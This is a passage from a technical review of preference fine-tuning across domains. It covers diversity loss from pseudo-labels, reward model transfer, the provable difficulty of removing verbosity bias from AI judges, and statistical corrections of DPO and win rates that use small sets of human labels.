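|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit only | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| News pseudo-labels | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

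With pseudo-labels, semantic diversity under SFT fell from 0.46 to 0.07, and a measure of variety in wording fell from 0.86 to 0.51. SFT alone had this effect, so the cause was imitating the teacher's narrow range of responses, not preference training. Kirk and colleagues found a similar collapse with PPO, but in their study reinforcement learning caused it.

GRPO avoided much of the loss in diversity. With pseudo-labels, its win rate on news was about 3 points lower than SFT's, but its semantic diversity was more than three times as high. Karouzos and colleagues credit reinforcement learning's exploration. That explanation is incomplete, because the policy started from the SFT model, which had little variety left to explore, and because PPO, which also uses reinforcement learning, was less varied than DPO on Reddit.

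The pseudo-labelled model also began to write similar summaries of different articles. In the researchers' examples, its summaries of articles about food trends, a Greek island and video technology in football all open with "The article discusses" and go on to what "the author" advises, describes or argues. The model trained with DPO on Reddit had summarised the same three articles in distinct voices. About 10% of the pseudo-labelled model's summaries used this template, compared with 0.2% of the human references and 10.5% of the teacher's own summaries, so the smaller model copied the template at about the teacher's rate.

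Some loss of variety is welcome in a summary. The pseudo-labelled models' summaries of the same article contradicted each other less, which the researchers see as a sign of more consistent facts. They recommend pseudo-labelling where reliability matters most, and mixed SFT or reinforcement learning for creative work. The recommendation for reliable work is premature, because a model can make the same mistake in every summary. Developers can at least detect the template without human labels by counting repeated openings and comparing samples.

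### Engineering answers to cooking questions

Fine-tuning on engineering questions barely changed Llama's win rate on cooking questions. It won 61.37% of comparisons before any fine-tuning, 61.45% after SFT and DPO, and 62.00% after GRPO. Karouzos and colleagues conclude from the small gaps that helpfulness depends little on the domain, but the gaps could equally mean that the engineering preferences taught the model almost nothing useful for cooking questions. Google's study had also found no meaningful gain from preference training on this dataset after correcting for length.

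Pseudo-labelled SFT raised the win rate on cooking to 76.04%. For OLMo, the win rate rose from 57.34% to 66.74%. As with news, most methods reached similar win rates when they used the teacher's responses.

The researchers also read some of the answers. One user asked why recipes put chopped vegetables under a roasting turkey, and whether string beans would work instead. The model trained only on engineering preferences explained how the vegetables stop the bird from sticking and the fat from smoking or catching fire. A model also trained to imitate cooking answers talked about stock and gravy. Under the standard prompt, the judge considered only which response was more helpful. It often rated both styles as helpful, so the first model's engineering style was not apparent from the scores.

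To examine this, the researchers wrote a domain-aware prompt in which the judge played a culinary critic. They asked for accurate, useful information in ordinary kitchen language and discouraged engineering jargon. Before writing the prompt, someone had to read the answers and decide that their style was a fault. That decision is debatable, because a cook who asks *why* may want to hear about heat and fat. A clearer fault is that neither the five sample answers nor the human reference made clear whether string beans would work.

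### Safety in a new domain

For the safety task, the teacher had instructions to decline harmful requests firmly while offering safe alternatives and useful information. OpenAI's moderation model then checked the trained models' responses for harmful content. This check suits the task better than a comparison with a reference, but, like Google's harmlessness test, it passes a policy that refuses everything. The moderation score doesn't measure whether the policy learned to offer safe alternatives and useful information.

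Janiak and colleagues measured both kinds of error, again with an AI judge. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model wrongly answered at the low-randomness sampling setting.

| Training | Similar to the training data | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 17.4 | 57.9 | 91.4 |
| ORPO | 7.4 | 39.0 | 50.1 |
| KTO | 4.5 | 31.2 | 37.1 |
| PPO | 6.1 | 18.0 | 0.4 |
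| DPO | 1.9 | 12.6 | 2.6 |

On familiar requests, the four preference methods were within 6 points of each other. On DataAdvisor they were up to 50 points apart, so testing only on familiar requests would have hidden most of the difference. All four refused fewer than 3% of harmless requests, which rules out blanket refusal as the explanation. Methods that learn from fixed data were among both the best and the worst at transferring, so sampling fresh responses was not essential for good transfer here. SFT's poor results are less informative because it was not trained on the safety data that the other methods used.

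### How far to trust the win rates

Karouzos and colleagues compared the choices of their judge, GPT-5-nano, with those of three volunteers per forum on 60 pairs of answers from each forum. Excluding ties, the judge's choices matched those of individual volunteers on 62–78% of engineering pairs and 62–80% of cooking pairs. The volunteers agreed with each other at similar rates, so the researchers consider the judge about as reliable as a person.

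The check is weaker than those percentages imply. Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The volunteer who agreed with the judge on 80% of cooking pairs had a kappa of only 0.30. This means chance alone would have produced about 71% agreement, as happens when both pick the same side in most pairs. With at most 60 pairs, each percentage is also uncertain by 10 points or more. The volunteers needed no knowledge of cooking or engineering, and they answered the same general question about helpfulness as the judge, so they were likely to miss the same faults of style or expertise.

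Nobody made a similar check of the news summaries, where the study reports its largest effects. The evaluation there is partly circular because the researchers used GPT-5-nano both to justify their pseudo-labels and to score the trained models. When shown 200 pairs from each target domain, GPT-5-nano preferred the teacher's response to the original in 96.5% of news pairs and 97.5% of cooking pairs. A policy that learned to write like the teacher would therefore do well whether the judge was responding to quality or to style.

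The comparison was also easy to win. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers had rated the news highlights below the first three sentences of the article. In the turkey example, the reference answer ignored the question and recommended roasting potatoes under the bird. Beating references like these is weak evidence that a response is good.

Length may also have raised the win rate of the pseudo-labelled summaries. In the three published examples, they are at least about twice as long as the references, and the win rate isn't corrected for length. The judging prompt did ask for concise summaries, which may have reduced this effect. Human ratings of a few hundred news summaries, matched for length, would resolve much of the uncertainty. The ordering of the methods is probably more reliable than the size of the gains, but pseudo-labelling's lead is the part of the ordering most likely to depend on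 the judge's preferences.

### Reward models outside their training data

The study leaves out the option of training a reward model on source preferences and using it to score responses to target prompts. This would need no teacher and no target responses.

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, report trouble with this approach at NVIDIA. They trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model on 82,000 preference pairs and used it to train 8- and 14-billion-parameter language models. Prompts unlike those in the reward model's data often made training unstable or caused it to collapse, so they used only prompts from that data. They also removed mathematics and competitive programming prompts, since programs could check those answers more reliably. An early run with the mathematics prompts included lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2%. These observations come from building a model,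 not from a controlled experiment, but the team had a strong incentive to use more prompts if it could.

The policy transferred much better than the reward model. This training contained no programming prompts, yet the 8-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench rose by more than 10 points. Wang and colleagues attribute such gains partly to less repetition and rambling. But the model's score for following exact instructions fell from 70.8% to 50.1%, because the reward model gave higher scores to responses with qualities people like, even when those qualities conflicted with a stated constraint. Later training with automatic checks of the constraints reversed this drop.

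Larger reward models handled unfamiliar responses better. On RewardBench, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 91.98% and the 72-billion-parameter version 95.15%. The difference was far greater in training, where policies raised their scores from the smaller model by writing longer answers, while response lengths stayed stable with the larger one. The smaller model needed a KL penalty, limits on extreme rewards and other adjustments to extend stable training from 350 steps to 950, whereas the larger one worked about as well without them.

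Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, measured how much of a reward model's loss in a new domain comes from poor labels. They reversed the Sheffield arrangement by using a smaller model (1 or 1.7 billion parameters) to label pairs for a larger one (8 billion). They trained on one preference dataset and tested on others of the same general kind, such as different collections of helpfulness comparisons.

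The larger model often beat its weak teacher on the source dataset, but this did not predict how well it would do on other datasets. One Llama reward model beat its teacher by 1.7 points on its source dataset, by 5.8 on a second and by only 0.6 on a third. On average, ordinary training on weak labels left the larger model 1.0 point below its ceiling on the source dataset and 6.4 points below it on other datasets. About 5.2 of those 6.4 points remained when it trained on the source dataset's original labels. Better source labels would therefore have recovered only about 1.2 points, much as a better teacher on Reddit posts did little for news summaries.

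Le and colleagues reduced the loss with a penalty that keeps the model's internal representations close to what they were before fine-tuning, much as the KL penalty does for output probabilities. When a Llama reward model was trained on one helpfulness dataset and tested on another, the penalty increased its lead over its weak teacher from 1.5 to 8.2 points. A Qwen model trained on the same data still did 2.6 points worse than its teacher on the second dataset. Without labels from the new domain, a developer could not tell which case applied.

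A new domain can also change what counts as a good answer. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether reward models adjust to such changes. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. Another model then wrote a separate prompt to suit each response. For a task about armed robbery, a terse, formal response matched a request for a precise legal definition, while a longer, casual one matched a request for an explanation for teenagers at a community workshop.

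Across 24 reward models and AI judges, the best accuracy on pairs was 69.97%, where chance is 50%. The best accuracy at picking the right response from all four was 49.27%, where chance is 25%. The reward model that was most accurate on pairs ranked all four responses the same way across three wordings of a request only 58% of the time. A much larger model prompted to rank the four directly was about as accurate but gave consistent rankings only 16% of the time.

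The benchmark also compared a reward model and a DPO policy from the same Llama-based family, using the DPO policy's learned probabilities as its scores. The reward model was right on 62.68% of pairs and the DPO policy on 55.38%. This fits the idea that preferences learned through DPO adapt less well to new requests, though one pair of models is weak evidence.

Language models wrote the requests and responses in *RMGAP*, other models did most of the checking, and people inspected a fifth of the data. *RMGAP* has no human accuracy figure to compare with the 70%, and Zhou and Li did not test whether higher scores lead to better policies. The benchmark is easier than a real change of domain in one respect, because each prompt indicates the style wanted, whereas the person asking about turkey never said they wanted a cook's answer instead of an engineer's.

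## Whether an AI judge's bias can be measured without human labels

The AI judge in the Sheffield study may have favoured the pseudo-labelled summaries partly because they were longer. Verbosity bias is a preference for longer or more elaborate answers regardless of their quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that a judge's verdicts alone, however many there are, don't contain the information needed to estimate the bias and subtract it. A developer can measure how a judge reacts to elaboration by showing it the same content in two forms, but someone must first decide that the two forms are equally good.

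### Why comparisons can't separate quality from bias

Xu and colleagues add two terms to the Bradley-Terry model. Each answer $i$ has a quality $\theta_i$ and a feature $x_i$, which is 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is terse. The chance that the judge prefers answer $a$, shown first, to answer $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b) + \kappa\big),$$

where $c$ is the judge's taste for elaboration and $\kappa$ is its preference for whichever answer comes first.

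Suppose answer A is terse, answer B is elaborate, and the judge has no position bias. Two quite different situations give the same verdicts:

| | Quality of A | Quality of B | Bias towards elaboration | A's total minus B's | Chance that the judge picks A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 | 38% |
| A and B are equal | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 | 38% |

A third possibility is that the judge has no bias and B is better, with a quality of 2.5.

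The general proof takes one line. Choose any number $\delta$, replace every quality $\theta_i$ with $\theta_i + \delta x_i$, and replace $c$ with $c - \delta$. Each answer's total, its quality plus any bonus for elaboration, is then

$$(\theta_i + \delta x_i) + (c - \delta)\,x_i = \theta_i + c\,x_i.$$

The $\delta$ terms cancel, so every answer's total and every predicted probability stay the same. Repeating comparisons or adding new pairs doesn't help, because the terms cancel there too. The verdicts determine only the apparent quality $\theta_i + c x_i$, up to a constant.

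Position bias is different because the same two answers can appear in either order, so Google's researchers could average it out. Xu and colleagues note that the underlying mathematics is familiar in statistics and psychometrics, and describe their contribution as showing that it undermines a common practice with AI judges.

They also checked the result on real verdicts. They fixed $c$ at a series of values, refitted the qualities and the position term each time, and recorded the log-likelihood of the observed verdicts. If the verdicts contained information about $c$, some values would fit worse than others. In all 48 pools of answers, the log-likelihood was the same to four decimal places at every value of $c$. The pools ranged from 240 to 6,320 comparisons, and even the largest gave no information about $c$.

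### What a corrected score assumes

Statistical software will still produce an estimate of the bias if the developer supplies a prior, an assumption about which values are likely before seeing any verdicts. Xu and colleagues assume that qualities and biases are probably close to zero. With $\phi$ as apparent quality and $N$ as the number of answers, the estimate is

$$\hat{c} = \frac{\lambda N\, \mathrm{Cov}(\phi, x)}{\lambda N\, \mathrm{Var}(x) + 1/\tau^2},$$

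where $\lambda$ and $\tau$ set the strength of the assumptions. With the study's usual settings ($\lambda = 1$ and $1/\tau^2 = 0.1$), the two answers above give an estimated bias of 0.42 and almost equal qualities. The estimate is the same whether the true bias is 1.5, 0.5 or zero. In effect, the prior treats most of the elaborate answers' advantage as bias, because it assumes that elaboration and quality are unrelated.

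Xu and colleagues first tested the correction on a task where that assumption holds. They built sets of 30 answers to a request for an overview of the Moon. Each answer contained six statements, each either true or false. In about half the answers, every statement had an authoritative-sounding clause that added no content. Five answers in each set were fully correct, and top-k recall was the share of those five that appeared in the judge's top five.

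They then tried two existing datasets in which longer answers tend to be better. SummEval has human ratings of machine-written summaries, and Nectar has GPT-4's rankings of chat answers. On Nectar, they measured recall of the top two answers.

| Test | Link between elaboration or length and quality | Recall before correction | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon answers, Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.50 | 0.82 |
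| Moon answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | None | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Moon answers, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | None | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Moon answers, GPT-4o mini | None | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Moon answers, DeepSeek-chat | None | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| SummEval | Positive | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Nectar | Positive | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The correction improved recall by 0.20–0.32 for these five biased judges. Only the Llama and Qwen results, with ten sets of answers each, are statistically significant; the others used three to five sets. A simpler method that removes the part of each score predicted by length worked equally well on average, so the gain doesn't depend on this particular model. Taking a majority vote over both orders didn't help.

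On SummEval and Nectar, the same correction removed real quality. In simulations, its benefit shrank as the correlation between quality and elaboration grew, and it became harmful once the correlation passed a point that ranged from 0.22 to 0.60. That point depended mainly on the strength of the true bias and the number of answers. There is therefore no general threshold, and a developer without trusted labels would not know the correlation.

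### Checking the correction with a few trusted labels

Xu and colleagues' first remedy is a gate that tests the correction against anchor labels, which are trusted verdicts on a small number of pairs. The developer ranks the answers with and without the correction, and keeps the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with the anchors at least as well as the original does.

They tested the gate with five judges and 60 pools, drawing 100 random sets of anchors from each pool.

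| Anchor labels | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction applied where elaboration was irrelevant to quality | 22% | 34% | 49% | 59% |
| Wrong approvals in 6,000 decisions | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recall with the gate where elaboration was irrelevant | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

With ten or more anchors, the gate never approved a harmful correction. But draws from the same pool aren't independent, so this counts as no failures in 60 pools, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 6%. With ten anchors, the gate also rejected about two-thirds of the corrections that suited the task. Always applying the correction in those pools would have given a recall of 0.85.

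The gate tests whether correcting for one named feature helps on one kind of task. It doesn't measure the size of the bias or detect unlisted features. Xu and colleagues also warn that a new kind of task needs a new check, because elaboration may be useful there. They allow the anchors to come from a stronger AI judge, which would make the gate fully automatic. But if that judge shares the bias, the uncorrected ranking will tend to agree with it more than the corrected one does, and the gate will leave the bias in place.

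### Showing the same content twice

The second remedy, paired rendering, needs no human labels. The developer writes each answer in a terse and an elaborate version and has the judge compare them. Since the two versions are equal in quality, $\theta$ cancels. The judge then chooses the elaborate version with probability $\sigma(c + \kappa)$ when it comes first and $\sigma(c - \kappa)$ when it comes second. Averaging the two log odds gives $c$.

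This separates the cases in the earlier example. A judge with a bias of 1.5 would choose the elaborate version 82% of the time, and one with a bias of 0.5 would choose it 62% of the time. Once the developer knows the bias, they can also tell from the ordinary comparisons whether A is better than B.

Xu and colleagues analysed the same verdicts twice, first assuming that each version of an answer had its own quality, then that both versions had the same quality. Only the second analysis produced evidence about the bias. With eight pairs of versions, the verdicts were about 49,000 times as probable under the best value of $c$ as under the worst value within one unit of it. With 40 pairs, the evidence was far stronger.

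The method measures how a change to an answer affects the judge's verdict, but not whether that effect is a mistake. The extra clauses in the Moon answers were written to add no information. A longer medical answer, however, might include a warning that the patient needs, and a judge would be right to prefer it. Someone who understands the target domain must therefore decide which differences are irrelevant, which still requires human judgement but takes far less work than judging thousands of pairs.

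Producing two versions of a text that differ in only one respect is also difficult. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, used GPT-4o to rewrite texts and found that it changed other things as well, such as correcting typing errors while making a negative review positive. They therefore rewrite each text twice and compare the two rewrites. Suppose a reward model gives a terse answer with typing errors a score of 2.0, and that elaboration adds 0.5 to the score and clean spelling adds 0.3. The elaborate rewrite also corrects the spelling, so it scores 2.8, and comparing it with the original overstates the effect of elaboration as 0.8. Rewriting the elaborate version to be terse again keeps the clean spelling and scores 2.3, so the difference between the two rewrites is the correct 0.5. This works if the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their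 effect on the score simply adds to that of the feature.

### Using several judges or adding noise

A panel of judges doesn't solve the problem if its members share a bias. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) proves a similar result for panels. In its simplest model, quality and an irrelevant feature each make the judges' scores rise and fall together, and nobody can tell from the scores alone which pattern comes from quality. An earlier method, *CARE* (2026), assumes that quality produces the strongest pattern the judges share. That assumption will often be reasonable, but it fails if the judges all strongly favour the same style.

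Shin and Sala instead rewrite some answers, check which combinations of the judges' scores change, and give those combinations less weight. Compared with the best existing method on each of 12 datasets, this reduced the average scoring error by 7.4% and raised accuracy on binary choices by 2.2 percentage points. To get these gains, they still used labelled examples to choose the types of rewrite and the strength of the correction.

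The correction also partly worked on formatting styles absent from its calibration data. When it was calibrated on one style of decorative formatting and tested on another, the judge's sensitivity fell 72–81% as much as when it was calibrated on the test style itself. Developers may therefore not need to anticipate every variant of a known bias, though an unrelated bias could still go unnoticed.

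Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, limit the effect of a measured bias without any labels. They change the format of the answers, record how much the judge's scores move, then compress the scores and add random noise. The method guarantees that a change of the tested kind will rarely shift the final scores by more than a chosen amount. Stable scores can still be wrong, however, because a judge that gave every answer the same score would also meet this guarantee.

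### Whether newer judges still prefer longer answers

Seven of the 15 judges in Xu and colleagues' study, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, found all five correct Moon answers without the correction. The researchers detected no verbosity bias in the frontier models they tested, though they had only one set of answers each for Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A perfect score shows only that any bias was too small to change the top five. For Claude Haiku 4.5, which slightly preferred terse answers, the correction lowered recall from 0.93 to 0.87.

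In a larger study, *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chat answers with expert preferences. For every judge, the correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict was about 0.01 or less. This seems to support the view that verbosity bias has faded, but Xu and colleagues' argument applies because these were ordinary comparisons between different answers. A correlation near zero could mean that the judges ignore length, or that a bias in one direction cancels a real link between length and quality in the other.

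*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested AI judges by adding filler to answers, with a positive score meaning a preference for longer answers. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, although Norman and colleagues had found correlations of only 0.001 and 0.003 for the same two models. The scales differ, but a near-zero correlation didn't rule out a strong reaction to filler. Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12 on the same test, a slight preference for concise answers.

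Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that more recent judges are biased against padding. They tested five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo had deliberately written one answer to be clearer than the other. Padding the clearer answer lowered the judges' median accuracy from 97% to 85%, while padding the less clear one barely changed it. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, showed the opposite bias, and its accuracy fell from 86% to 72% when the less clear answer was padded. A correction that assumed every judge is biased toward longer answers would therefore make the newer judges' bias worse.

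Other features had larger effects. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone reduced the newer judges' median accuracy from 97% to 30%. On another set of questions, adding an invented citation to the better answer reduced accuracy from 67% to 31%. A developer who tested only for verbosity would have missed both effects. But some of these reactions may be justified, since padding or an angry tone can make a good answer worse, and the citations were fake. Lukassen and colleagues did not have people judge the altered answers, so their tests show how strongly the judges react but not how often they are wrong.

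### What this implies for training

Xu and colleagues studied only ranking, so the consequences for fine-tuning are an inference from their proof. A reward model that fits a biased judge's verdicts will learn apparent quality. In the two-answer example, B's apparent quality is 0.5 higher than A's. If both answers start out equally likely, the best policy under the KL penalty makes B 1.6 times as likely as A at $\beta = 1$ and 148 times as likely at $\beta = 0.1$.

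Training and its records would be identical whether B was as good as A or a full point worse. If B was as good, only the policy's style would change, but if B was worse, the policy's answers would get worse as the reward rose.

Real reward models don't assign a separate quality to every answer, so the proof doesn't apply to them exactly. But a language model can easily recognise elaboration, and a reward model can include a bonus for it. The verdicts alone wouldn't show how much of that bonus was deserved. The damage could also be greater than in ranking, because a policy can learn to write ever more elaborate answers, while ranking only orders existing ones.

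A correction for the judge's bias may also fail in a new domain. If detailed answers are better on an engineering forum but tedious on a cooking forum, a correction that works well on engineering labels could be wrong for cooking, and the judge's verdicts on cooking answers would not reveal the error.

A bias can affect training even when it doesn't change which answer wins. Lukassen and colleagues also tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without generating text. On 19–24% of prompts, an invented citation, a change of order, a claimed majority opinion or an emotional tone moved the typical model's probability by more than 0.10 without changing its verdict. These shifts would not affect training on hard labels, but they would reach the policy through soft labels and direct scores, both of which Google's researchers used.

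Shin and Sala suggest training reward models on paired versions to teach them to ignore surface features. With the soft-label loss from Google's study, a developer could label each terse and elaborate pair 0.5, which would push the reward model towards scoring both versions the same. Shin and Sala have not tested this in training. It would reduce only the preferences that someone had thought to include in the pairs, and if the longer versions contained something useful, the reward model would learn to ignore that too.

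## Correcting AI rankings with a small set of human labels

Xu and colleagues proved that an AI judge's verdicts alone can't reveal its bias, but comparing them with human verdicts on some of the same pairs can. A developer can have the judge label thousands of pairs, have people label a few hundred of them, and subtract the average difference between the AI and human labels. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies this correction to DPO and gets results close to those from training only on correct labels. But thousands of AI labels may add little to a few hundred human ones, and human labels from one domain don't correct the judge in another.

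### Correcting a win rate

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer model A's answers to model B's. An AI judge compares 10,000 pairs of answers and prefers A's in 70% of them. The developer then draws another 200 pairs at random from the same source and has both the judge and a person label each one. On these pairs, the judge prefers A 68% of the time and people prefer A 58% of the time. The judge seems to overstate A's win rate by 10 points, so the corrected estimate is 60%.

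This method is known as prediction-powered inference. Let $s$ be 1 if a person prefers A's answer and 0 otherwise, and let $\tilde{s}$ be the judge's verdict on the same scale. With $N$ pairs that only the judge has labelled and $n$ checked pairs, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j - \tilde{s}_j).$$

The corrected estimate adds the judge's average once and subtracts it once, so the judge's bias cancels on average. The developer doesn't need to know whether the bias comes from length, tone or something nobody has noticed. Pooling the 200 human labels with the 10,000 AI labels would barely help, because the combined figure would still be 69.8%.

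The corrected estimate can still be imprecise. Its variance is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{s})}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{s}-s)}{n},$$

and the second term depends on how often the judge and people disagree. The table shows two ways in which the 200 checked pairs could produce the same 10-point correction.

| | 30% disagreement | 12% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers A, person prefers B | 40 pairs | 22 pairs |
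| Judge prefers B, person prefers A | 20 pairs | 2 pairs |
| Standard error of the corrected estimate | 3.8 points | 2.4 points |
| Standard error from the 200 human labels alone | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |
| Standard error with the best weighting of the two | 3.2 points | 2.3 points |

With 30% disagreement, the variance of $\tilde{s}-s$ is 0.30 − 0.10², or 0.29. Dividing by 200 and adding the small first term gives 0.00147, whose square root is 0.038. The developer would get a more precise answer by ignoring the 10,000 AI labels. In this example, the correction improves on human labels alone only if the judge and people disagree on fewer than about 25% of pairs.

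A weighted average of the corrected estimate and the human-only estimate avoids this problem. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the best weight for the corrected estimate as

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,\tilde{s})}{(1+n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{s})}.$$

With this weight, the result is never less precise than the human labels alone. At 30% disagreement, the weight is about 0.4, which gives an estimate of 58.8%. The 10,000 AI labels then add as much precision as about 30 extra human labels would. At 12% disagreement, they match the effect of more than 250.

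For open-ended tasks, 30% is more realistic than 12%. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed on only 72% of Reddit summary comparisons, so even an excellent judge would often disagree with a single person's label. Reaching 12% would probably require a task with clearer answers, or a vote by several people on each pair.

### Correcting the training loss

Xia and colleagues apply the same subtraction to DPO. For a prompt $x$ with responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, let $m$ be the margin inside the $\sigma$ of the DPO loss, which measures how strongly the policy favours $y_1$ over $y_2$ compared with the reference model. If $z$ is 1 when $y_1$ is the preferred response and 0 when $y_2$ is, the ordinary DPO loss for the pair is $\ell(z) = -\log\sigma\big((2z-1)\,m\big)$. Writing $\hat{z}$ for the judge's label and $z$ for the human one, the debiased loss is

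$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in \mathrm{AI}} \ell_i(\hat{z}_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in \mathrm{human}} w_j\big[\ell_j(\hat{z}_j) - \ell_j(z_j)\big].$$

The first sum is the usual loss on the AI labels. The second uses pairs with both AI and human labels to estimate how far the judge's errors have shifted that loss. The weight $w_j$ adjusts for differences between the two sets of responses, and equals 1 if both sets come from the same model.

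The bracket in the correction is zero when the judge and the person agree. When they disagree, it equals $-\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m) = -m$, where $m$ is the policy's margin in favour of the judge's choice. The pair therefore adds $w_j m/n$ to the loss. The gradient of this term with respect to $m$ is constant, so it pushes the policy away from the judge's choice equally strongly at any margin.

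The win-rate example shows how this changes what the policy learns. Suppose A's answers all share a style that B's lack, and the policy can learn only one margin $m$ in favour of that style. With the AI labels alone, the loss is lowest where $\sigma(m) = 0.70$, a margin of 0.85. People's labels on the disputed pairs switch a net 10% of all pairs from A to B, which adds $0.10m$ to the loss. The minimum then moves to the corrected win rate, $\sigma(m) = 0.60$, a margin of 0.41.

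A constant push also has no natural stopping point, so a policy flexible enough to memorise the disputed pairs could keep lowering the loss without learning anything about other pairs. Xia and colleagues' theory rules this out by assuming bounded rewards and a policy class of limited complexity.

The weight handles human-labelled responses that came from a different model or from people:

$$w(y_1,y_2 \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{AI}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{Hum}}(y_1 \mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{AI}}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{Hum}}(y_2 \mid x)}.$$

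Here $\pi_{\mathrm{AI}}$ is the source of the responses in the AI-labelled data, and $\pi_{\mathrm{Hum}}$ is the source of those in the human-labelled data. If one response in a human-labelled pair is twice as likely to come from $\pi_{\mathrm{AI}}$ as from $\pi_{\mathrm{Hum}}$, and the other is 1.5 times as likely, the pair gets a weight of $2 \times 1.5 = 3$. This weighting makes the human-labelled pairs resemble the AI-labelled ones.

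Such ratios become extreme for long texts. If one source gives each token a probability 10% higher than the other does, the ratio is about 45 for a 40-token summary and about 2,000 for a pair of them. In a later revision of their paper, Xia and colleagues estimate the ratio by training a classifier to tell the two kinds of response apart, then limit every weight to between 0.8 and 1.25. The limits keep training stable, but they note that this introduces a bias of its own. For example, a true weight of 3 is reduced to 1.25, which leaves the correction incomplete.

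They also prove a bound on how much average reward the trained policy loses compared with the best possible one:

$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon}\left[\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}} + \sqrt{\nu}\,\lVert\hat{w}-w\rVert\right]\right).$$

Here $v$ measures the complexity of the policy class, $\nu$ is the rate at which the judge and people disagree, $\hat{w}$ is the estimated weight, and $\epsilon$ is a lower limit on the reference model's probabilities and on the weights. Adding AI labels shrinks only the first term. Cutting disagreement from 30% to 12% shrinks the second term as much as collecting 2.5 times as many human labels would.

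### Results against mixed and fully correct labels

In the first version of the paper, Xia and colleagues tested debiased DPO on three tasks: continuing film reviews in a positive tone, summarising Reddit posts, and answering single questions helpfully. The policies were small, with 125 million parameters for the reviews and 1.5 billion for the other tasks. For each task, the researchers randomly flipped 40% of the labels in a fully labelled dataset to imitate a poor judge, then restored the correct labels on a fifth of the pairs.

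They compared their method with ordinary DPO on the mixture of flipped and correct labels, and with DPO on the original dataset. The correct labels came from people for summaries and dialogue, and from GPT-4o mini for the reviews. The table gives win rates in per cent, and the last three rows are for sampling with low randomness.

| Task | SFT | Mixed labels | Debiased DPO | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
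| Film reviews, against SFT | – | 83.9 | 93.3 | 96.1 |
| Summaries, against references | 47.8 | 65.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 |
| Dialogue, against references | 44.0 | 55.3 | 67.1 | 68.0 |
| Dialogue with a weak AI judge, against references | 48.3 | 72.3 | 79.1 | 83.7 |

On the three main tasks, the correction closed 77–92% of the gap between mixed and fully correct labels. Naive mixing performed much worse with the same human labels. This may help explain why Google's mixture of human and AI labels did no better than human labels alone, although Google's judge was far more accurate than one that is wrong 40% of the time.

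Random flips do not simulate a biased judge well. Wilson and colleagues' experiments with flipped rewards showed that random errors weaken the training signal without changing its direction, whereas a judge that favours longer responses can teach the policy the wrong preference.

The last row of the table is more realistic. A 1.7-billion-parameter model acted as the judge, a 30-billion-parameter model stood in for people, and the two agreed on 62% of pairs. The correction closed only 60% of the gap. The larger model also scored the final answers, so this row shows how well the method recovers one AI model's preferences from another's labels.

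The checked pairs in the three main tests were also a random sample of the same data. The true weights were therefore all 1, so those tests did not measure how well the weighting works. The later revision uses a harder test in both respects. Its judge for summaries, for example, always picks the longer summary when the two differ by more than 4.5 words, and the responses in the checked pairs come from a different source.

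### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues ask how far any correction of this kind can reduce the need for human labels. They define the sample efficiency factor $\tau$ as the variance of the human-only estimate divided by the variance of the corrected one. If $\tau$ is 2, then 200 human labels with the judge's help are as informative as 400 without it. They prove that no unbiased method can exceed

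$$\tau \le \frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true scores. Even an unlimited number of AI verdicts can't raise this ceiling. In the win-rate example, the correlation is 0.37 at 30% disagreement and 0.76 at 12%, which gives ceilings of about 1.2 and 2.4.

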